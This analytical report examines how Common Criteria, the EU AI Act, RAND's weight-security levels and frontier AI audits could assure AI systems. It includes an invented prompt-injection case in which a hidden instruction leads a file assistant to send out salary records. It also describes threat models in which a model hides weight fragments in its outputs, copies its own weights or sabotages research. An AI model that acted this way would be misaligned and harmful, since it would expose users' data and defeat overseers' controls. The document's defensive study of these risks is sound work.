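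Language models also usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, treats this as a conflict with the standard's basic principle that a given input produces a predictable output.

Randomness is probably a smaller difficulty than sensitivity to wording. Evaluators already assess random number generators, and a developer can often make a model's answers largely repeatable by turning off random sampling. The model might still answer one question safely and a slightly reworded version dangerously, and no laboratory can test every wording.

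A laboratory could instead test a sample and make a statistical claim. A model that accepts 1% of the harmful requests it should refuse would pass 300 randomly chosen tests only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 correct refusals are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a model with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). The actual chance may be higher, because attackers choose the requests most likely to work.

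### Certificates that leave out the AI

Under the present rules, a vendor can avoid the problem by making no claims about the AI. *Certification Report Vectra Platform* (2026), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, covers a product that uses AI to look for signs of attack in network traffic. CSEC certified the product in February 2026 at EAL2, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws.

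The detection software is inside the target of evaluation, but none of the seven claimed security features concerns how well it detects attacks. The features include audit logs, administrators' logins and encrypted connections. Despite its name, the security policy P.DETECT requires only that security-related events be recorded and analysed so that people can be held responsible. The evaluators' additional tests also focused on logs, logins and connections. The product could therefore meet the requirements even if it missed every intruder on the customer's network.

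The evaluated configuration also has no connection to outside networks, and administrators install updates by hand. Vectra AI's *Vectra Platform Security Target* (2025) went through 28 versions between May 2022 and November 2025, many of them in response to the evaluators.

The certificate gives a buyer some reason to trust that outsiders cannot easily take over the detector, which matters because the device sees so much traffic. But a buyer could easily assume that the certificate also covers the AI. In March 2025, for example, the firewall vendor Clavister announced an EAL4+ certificate for its "AI-powered" software. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the security target did not include the AI functions.

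### Four proposals

The table compares four proposals. Three were on the programme of the Common Criteria conference in Rome on 1 October 2026, and the fourth, ISO/IEC 26160, is a project of the committee that maintains the Common Criteria standard.

| Proposal | What a vendor would claim | What evaluators would test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 26160 | The usual functions, and possibly new ones specific to AI | The usual evidence, with added notes on how to examine AI | Which claims a particular type of product should make |
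| ANSSI's working group | Depends on the product | Products containing an AI model, using Common Criteria methods with some extensions | Requirements for particular uses or assurance levels |
| CLR Labs' profile | The product protects assets specific to AI | Whether ordinary penetration testing can compromise those assets | Probably attacks that mislead the model through its normal inputs |
| Untrusted component | Conventional software limits what the model can do | That software, and whether the model can bypass it | Whether the model's answers are correct or harmless |

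**ISO/IEC 26160** would keep the existing framework and explain how to apply it to AI products. ISO/IEC plans notes on the assurance requirements and the evaluators' work units, and is considering a new class of functional requirements for AI. A note might explain what evaluators should examine when a requirement calls for source code. The code that runs a model reveals little about its behaviour, so evaluators may also need the training data and the weights.

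The notes would help laboratories work consistently, but the new functional requirements would be harder to develop. Without them, evaluators could study a model's training in detail but would have no claim about its behaviour to check.

The project began on 3 February 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. In its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), the responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, asked for a first draft by 12 June and comments by 31 July. The group's development tracks last 18, 24 or 36 months, so publication would fall between August 2027 and February 2029 if the project keeps to one of them. The group is also studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation, which assumes a product on the customer's premises, fits AI and cloud services.

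ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, started its working group in 2025 with French laboratories and other organisations. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the resulting methods as generic, so laboratories could apply them to a chatbot or a camera. This makes evaluations harder to compare, because two vendors could follow the same method and make quite different claims, as they could before protection profiles became common.

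At the time of the conference, ANSSI was still seeking a way to get international approval. One obstacle is that recognition is capped at EAL2 unless an international technical community writes a collaborative profile. The *Liaison Statement* from the standard's users' forum (CCUF, 2026) lists nine active technical communities in March 2026. None was for AI, but the forum planned to discuss AI as a possible subject for a new one. It also scheduled another hour on AI evaluations for 28 September (CCUF, 2026).

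**CLR Labs**, a French testing laboratory, has written a modular protection profile for any machine-learning system. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts this profile with evaluations that focus on exploiting the model. CLR Labs' evaluators would use conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, targeting AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard.

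Laboratories already know how to check whether an intruder could reach an asset, such as the training data, through a badly protected server and change it. But an attacker who puts a misleading sticker on a road sign does not need to break into anything, because the camera captures the sticker as part of an ordinary image. Penetration testing of the servers would not find this weakness. A modular profile might fill the gap by including a module for such attacks.

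**The untrusted-component approach** avoids relying on the model. ICCC (2026) lists Seth Nielson, chief executive of Crimson Vista, as the speaker. The proposal places the language model outside the TSF, the parts of a product that enforce its security claims. Conventional programs that follow fixed rules, called "mediators", stand between the model and anything it could damage. The presenters offer this as a way to certify products at EAL2 immediately, under the existing standard. For the longer term, they suggest adding packages of requirements to protection profiles to limit a model's variable outputs. This suggestion resembles the new class under consideration for ISO/IEC 26160.

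### Scoring attacks on a model

Evaluators who do test the model itself will need to decide which successful attacks matter. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) describes a companion project, ISO/IEC 25959, which is preparing an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. This kind of image recognition is used in face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance. ISO/IEC 25959 was a working draft in March 2026. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the editors are also developing attack scenarios for language models and AI agents, and may later test their scores on a model product.

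Under the existing table, whether a product passes can depend on whether its model's weights stay secret. Suppose designing the misleading road-sign sticker takes a few days (1 point), a proficient attacker (3), ordinary equipment (0) and easy access (1). That totals 5 points before counting knowledge of the target. If the attacker also needs the model's weights and only a few employees have access to them, evaluators could count them as critical knowledge and add 11 points. The total of 16 is enough to pass at AVA_VAN.3, the step included in EAL4. If someone publishes the weights, the score falls back to 5 and the product fails, although the product itself has not changed. Attackers can also sometimes design such attacks on a similar public model, in which case the 11 points were never justified.

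### An assistant with access to files

An invented example shows how much the untrusted-component approach can establish. A company gives its staff an assistant that finds, summarises and edits documents. Maria, in the personnel department, has permission to read 4,000 files, including salary records. She asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's proposal. The supplier has hidden an instruction in the proposal to collect the salary records and send them to an outside address, and the model follows it.

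The model can't open files or network connections itself. It has to ask a mediator, which checks each request against fixed rules.

| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens only files that Maria may read | Yes | The mediator checks her permissions for every request |
| The log shows every file the assistant opened | Yes | The mediator writes the log, and the model cannot change it |
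| The assistant changes a file only with Maria's approval | Yes, but she may approve a harmful change | The mediator must show her the actual change; the model's description could mislead her |
| The assistant sends nothing outside the company | Only if the mediator covers every route | An answer could contain an image link that makes Maria's computer send data to an outside server |
| The assistant opens only the files it needs | No | The mediator knows what Maria may read, not what the task requires |
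| The summary is accurate and ignores hidden instructions | No | Both depend on the model |

The salary records are among the files Maria may read, so the mediator lets the model open them. Whether they then leave the company depends on whether the fourth claim is true. The vendor could reduce the danger by having Maria select the files for each task. If she selects only the proposal, the model can open one file instead of 4,000, but it can no longer search for documents for her. A stricter mediator lets the vendor make stronger claims but makes the assistant less useful.

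Evaluators could replace the model with a test program that sends the mediator forbidden file names, malformed requests and requests in another employee's name, so they would not need to trick the model into misbehaving. Another laboratory could repeat these tests exactly. The vendor would also have to explain in its security architecture description, which EAL2 requires, why the model cannot bypass the mediator or tamper with it. Since no claim depends on the model's behaviour, the vendor might be able to replace the model without a full re-evaluation, provided the new one has no additional access.

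EAL2 is probably too low for an assistant with access to valuable files. It covers only attacks that need Basic attack potential, and the model itself may be capable of stronger ones. The attack on HAWK showed that AI can now do difficult security work in days. A misbehaving model could look for flaws in the mediator from a position that most outside attackers never reach, and it could make many attempts. When rating an attack, evaluators should therefore assume that the model is hostile from the start and add no points for the effort of corrupting it.

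Within those limits, this proposal is the most convincing of the four for products that act on a user's behalf, because a buyer can tell which claims hold whatever the model does. It offers almost nothing for a product like Vectra's, whose main security benefit is the model's judgement, because a mediator cannot make a detector notice an intruder it has missed.

### The EU AI Act and the draft standard

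European law gives vendors another reason to want certificates that cover AI. The AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets this requirement if it has a certificate from a recognised European cybersecurity scheme, but only to the extent that the certificate covers it. EUCC certificates could serve this purpose.

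The condition makes the content of the security target legally important. Article 15 of the Act calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. An EUCC certificate that covered only logins, logs and encrypted connections would not support a presumption about either. A certificate for Maria's assistant would help show that it controls access to files, but the vendor would need other evidence that the model resists misleading inputs.

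The vendor could look for that evidence in prEN 18282, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it deals with the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems throughout their life. It covers the same attacks as Article 15, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It is also meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it also creates a presumption of compliance, so a vendor might not need a certificate.

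CLR Labs' profile would connect the two routes by taking its assets from the standard prEN 18282 and its evaluation methods from the Common Criteria. However, the standard covers misleading inputs, so ordinary penetration testing would probably address only part of it. The standard was still a draft when CLR Labs described the profile for the October conference.

The dates in the Act have also been in doubt. As adopted in 2024, it applied the requirements for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and for AI in products that already need safety assessments, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. Vendors' deadlines depend on the final amendment. Even December 2027 would come before ISO/IEC 26160 is finished,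 unless the working group keeps to its fastest track. Vendors that want a Common Criteria certificate by that date will probably have to use the existing requirements and find separate evidence about the model.

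## Frontier model weights: security levels, audits and a trial security target

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The theft of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could affect people far beyond the developer. Most of the people who need assurance are therefore not buyers. They include governments and members of the public, who cannot inspect the developer's computers or choose another supplier.

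In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) focuses on weights partly because stealing them spares a thief the expense of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but a thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because they take up terabytes and few people need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design. RAND does not cover tampering with models or misuse of legitimate access.

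### Five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five classes of attacker and a matching security level (SL) for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the classes and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

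| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | Some of the measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | Interfaces that hinder copying; two independent layers of security |
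| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and similar institutions | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Hardware limits on output; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

Insiders have much less money than the syndicates in the same class, but they already have access.

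RAND calls the measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its confidence in them falls as the levels rise. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. SL4 and SL5 are therefore compromises between these views.

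According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 11 of the 12 AI developers with published safety policies included measures to secure model weights. Estimates of how well they do so are mostly informed guesses. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A later commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3 and adds that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated attackers. If so, RAND's headcounts are already out of date, because ten people with such a model could do work that used to take many more.

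### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft of the standard is Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft lists security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, though contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

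The draft is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. For each control, it reproduces NIST's text and adds what an AI company should do differently. NIST's control on dual authorisation, for example, lets an organisation decide which actions need two people's approval. The overlay applies this control to operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. Companies that already use NIST's controls can see what is new. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis of gaps in existing standards, also recommends starting from NIST's controls. NIST published a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), in July.

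Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. The network that handles the protected models has no connection to the outside world. It contains *Weight Enclaves*, the only places where software can read the weights directly. Each enclave is in one building, runs only tested and signed programs, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

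The buildings follow rules adapted from those for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.

The threat model includes the AI itself, which might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat. The draft has no measures specifically against it, on the grounds that defences against states largely overlap with those against a misbehaving model. They do overlap in the limit on outgoing data, which works the same way whoever is sending, but less so in vetting, because a model has no employment history to check.

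The draft's largest gap is that a company could follow all of it without any outsider confirming that it had. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, and the company's own clearances replace the government's. The draft covers ten of NIST's control families but omits the one on assessment and authorisation, which a later version may take from an existing government baseline. For now, the company would fill all the roles that Common Criteria divides among the developer, the laboratory and the scheme.

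### What each number measures

| Number | What it applies to | What a higher number means |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | A product | Evaluators checked the claims more thoroughly |
| AVA_VAN step | A product | Evaluators searched harder for flaws, usually on behalf of a stronger attacker |
| Security level (SL) | A company's protection of its weights | The protection should stop an attacker with more people, time and money |

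An SL resembles the part of an AVA_VAN step that specifies the attacker. RAND's benchmarks include tests, such as attacks by hired experts at SL3 and above, but a level does not depend on anyone judging that it has been met. "SL4" could therefore describe a plan, a company's self-assessment or the result of a year-long inspection.

RAND's attackers can be placed roughly on the Common Criteria's attack potential scale. The table assumes that each class of attacker spends all its time on one attack, with unlimited access to the target and no confidential knowledge of it, so access and knowledge both score 0.

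| Attacker class | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Attack potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 1 (a week) | 3 | 0 | 4 | Basic |
| SL2 | 4 (a month) | 6 | 0 | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| SL3 | 10 (three months) | 8 | 4 | 22 | High |
| SL4 | 19 (a year) | 8 | 7 | 34 | Beyond High |
| SL5 | 19 (several years) | 8 | 9 | 36 | Beyond High |

The scale's upper limit falls between SL3 and SL4. Even AVA_VAN.5 fails a product only for attacks that score 24 or less. A crime syndicate that needed four months instead of three would score 25, which is over the limit. Above that, the scale hardly distinguishes between attackers. It has no factor for the number of people and treats all attacks longer than six months alike, so a $10 million operation and a $1 billion one score two points apart.

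RAND also gives a reason to distrust effort scores when the attacker is a state. A state that has spent years building tools can reuse them, so its next attack takes far less effort than the same attack would take a newcomer. The points for time and equipment could therefore make an attack look infeasible when a state could carry it out in an afternoon.

### A trial security target

The security target below is an invented example of how the Common Criteria approach might apply to weights. No company has used it. It covers a company's enclave that stores one model's weights and uses them to answer questions from the company's researchers.

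**Boundary.** The target of evaluation consists of the storage servers, the processors and AI accelerators that run the model, the encryption key store, and the gateway through which questions enter and answers leave. It also includes one fixed version of their software. The building, the staff, the chip factories and the computers used for training are part of the operational environment. The model is inside the enclave, but no claim depends on it behaving well.

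**Threats.**

- An outsider who has taken over the company's office network copies the weights through the gateway.
- Malicious software on an enclave server reads the weights while they are decrypted.
- The model hides pieces of its own weights in its answers.

**Assumptions.**

- *Staff:* the people with access are honest, and nobody can bribe or threaten them into helping a thief.
- *Suppliers:* the chips and their built-in software contain no hidden functions.
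- *Premises:* no intruder reaches the equipment, and no readable signals leave the room.
- *Copies:* there is no less protected copy of the weights elsewhere.

**Requirements and evidence.** The first two requirements are adapted from the SL5 Standard. The last combines memory isolation with attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe both techniques in a paper on confidential inference.

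| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A hardware device limits everything that leaves the enclave to 1 gigabyte a day | The device's design; evaluators take control of a server inside and try to send more |
| The enclave runs only programs that two authorised people have signed after testing | Evaluators try to run an altered program, an unsigned one and one with a single signature |
| An accelerator receives the decryption key only after proving its identity and software, and nothing else on the server can read the decrypted weights | Evaluators request the key with altered software, then take over the server and try to read the weights from memory |

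According to the rationale, malicious software cannot start without two signatures. If it gets in through a flaw in an approved program, it still cannot read the accelerator's memory. An outsider or a model that finds another way to the weights can send out only 1 gigabyte a day. At that rate, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Stealing a compressed copy would take less time.

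One gigabyte is about 170 million words, which is plenty for a research group, but a public service would need far more. If a billion people each received 1,000 words a day, the daily total would be about 6 terabytes, three times the size of the weights. A thief would still have to hide the weights in the answers and collect them, but a limit that high would no longer stop the theft. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

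### How much rests on the assumptions

Even if the enclave passed a laboratory's tests of all three requirements, the assumptions about staff, suppliers and premises would exclude three categories that contain 15 of RAND's 38 attacks: 5 that work through people, 3 through the supply chain and 7 through physical access. The certificate would cover ordinary digital attacks, on which RAND's experts had fairly uniform views, but leave out three of the categories on which they disagreed most.

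An invented example shows how much risk the assumption about staff can leave out. Suppose 50 people have access, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of giving in to a bribe or a threat. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If theft requires two people, the chance that at least two give in is about 2.6%. With the same two-person requirement, reducing the group to ten lowers the chance to about 0.1%. This supports the experts who told RAND to cut access to the low tens. But the calculation treats each person's decision as independent, and an intelligence agency could approach several people at once or get its own candidates hired. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5.

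The evaluation could also cover physical attacks that the target now assumes the premises prevent. The target would replace the part of that assumption about intruders with a threat, such as a technician who spends an hour alone with the equipment. It would then require the accelerators to protect the weights even from somebody who opens the case. Evaluators would test this by attacking sample accelerators with probes and lasers, as they do with smart card chips.

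The enclave would pass with the assumption, but it would now probably fail. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. The failure would be more useful than the pass, because the company would learn from it that it needs to guard the room more heavily or press its chip supplier for a better design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such hardware features take years to develop.

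Including suppliers in the evaluation would mean inspecting chip factories, most of which belong to other companies. Including staff would be harder still, because the Common Criteria are not designed for assessing people. Somebody would have to audit the organisation by examining how it hires, monitors and dismisses them.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits and grades them by how much confidence they justify. The audits would cover theft of model weights, misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and social harms such as emotional dependence.

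| AI Assurance Level | Typical length and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to one system and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
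| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

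Much of this comes from other fields. Financial auditors distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Engineers in safety-critical industries write safety cases, a kind of assurance case, and auditors at AAL-2 would check most or all of the company's. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3 and above, the audited company would no longer pay its auditors directly, which would address the conflict of interest that Anderson and Fuloria described.

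An AAL, like an EAL, measures how thorough the checking was. Unlike an EAL, it also grades how dishonest the company could be without the auditors noticing. At AAL-2, the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

A reader needs both the SL, to know what the auditors found, and the AAL, to know who checked. A result written as "SL3, confirmed at AAL-2" would give both, much as Shapiro wanted the Windows certificate to read "CAPP/EAL4". The reader would still need to know which models and buildings the auditors had examined.

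### The case against certifying a product

Brundage and colleagues argue that a correct finding from examining one product can lead to a wrong conclusion. They call these mistakes *abstraction errors* and describe four kinds, all of which could affect the trial enclave.

- The company may have many models. An audit of the best-protected one shows nothing about an experimental version on a researcher's server.
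- Settings change. An engineer might raise the gateway's limit for a large experiment and forget to lower it.
- Safe parts can form an unsafe whole. Each approved program might be harmless, but two of them together could provide a way to send out the weights.
- The strongest protection may be in the wrong place. A company can guard its public service well and leave its training computers exposed.

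Rapid change makes all of these problems worse. A Common Criteria evaluation can take a year, while Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when any of them changes. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management periodically, return after major releases or incidents, and monitor settings continuously.

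This is a strong argument against treating a product certificate as a verdict on a company, but a weaker one against product certificates in general. A laboratory's test of the enclave's output limit would be valuable evidence in a company-wide audit, as long as nobody mistook it for the whole audit. Two teams auditing an organisation may also reach different conclusions if they interview different employees, a problem that prescribed laboratory tests largely avoid. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. Their examples show how a narrow audit could mislead, but not how often this has happened.

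Some facilities might also change slowly enough to certify. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that would only run finished models. They would use fixed software, devices that let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs for critical components. RAND goes further than it did in 2024 and considers them feasible with existing technology, but only because the design is so restrictive. The restrictions make the buildings unsuitable for a busy research company, but would also make them easier to evaluate. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

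### Lessons from seven compliance regimes

Somebody also has to decide which companies must be audited and what happens if they fail. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compared seven American regimes that enforce security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such regimes need a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or the loss of benefits for companies that fail to comply. Where one of these elements was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common. Successful regimes also matched their demands to each company's risk and resources, and consulted the companies affected.

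From this, Mitch and colleagues developed four options for AI. The last column adds the closest parallel among the Common Criteria cases.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a new government body | High | High | High | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium | NIAP's list |
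| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low | British payment terminals |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | None |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the parallels suggest where some might be wrong. Compliance with industry certification can be high if the industry controls access to the market, as it does for British terminals, which need a certificate from an industry scheme. AI developers have no equivalent of the banks to shut out a company that refuses. NIAP can influence switch vendors through federal purchasing because they want government customers, but a company that keeps its best model for its own research has nothing to submit for approval. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of frontier models' value to come from such internal use.

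Only the government-enforced option is explicitly meant to protect against states. It would include in-person inspections and break-in attempts by government experts. Those experts may be the only people who can imitate the two strongest attackers RAND describes, because such attackers' methods are often secret.

### Auditors at the end of 2026

At the start of 2026, outsiders usually saw AI companies' confidential information under private agreements. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at AAL-1. Outsiders also reviewed the safety work for OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. The public rarely sees the terms of such agreements, and the company can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

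A Common Criteria scheme has an official duty to review each laboratory's work, while these evaluators depend for access, and sometimes for funding, on the goodwill of the companies they examine. A company's influence over publication also matters more for weights than for most subjects, because the company has good reason to withhold details such as the location of a server or the nature of an unrepaired flaw. A supervisory body that read the full text could tell whether an omission protects the weights or the company's reputation, but a reader of the published version cannot.

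The White House has since asked for auditors at more companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

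Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

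Awkwardly, the companies will choose their auditors before they have settled the standards. Under the Common Criteria, the security target comes first and the laboratory checks the product against it. An auditor hired in December could help write sensible standards in January, but it would then judge the company against rules it had helped draft, and the company could replace the auditor. The accord is also not binding. Of the four elements that Mitch and colleagues identified, it has someone in charge, the beginnings of requirements and a plan for verification, but no legal penalty for a company that misses a deadline.
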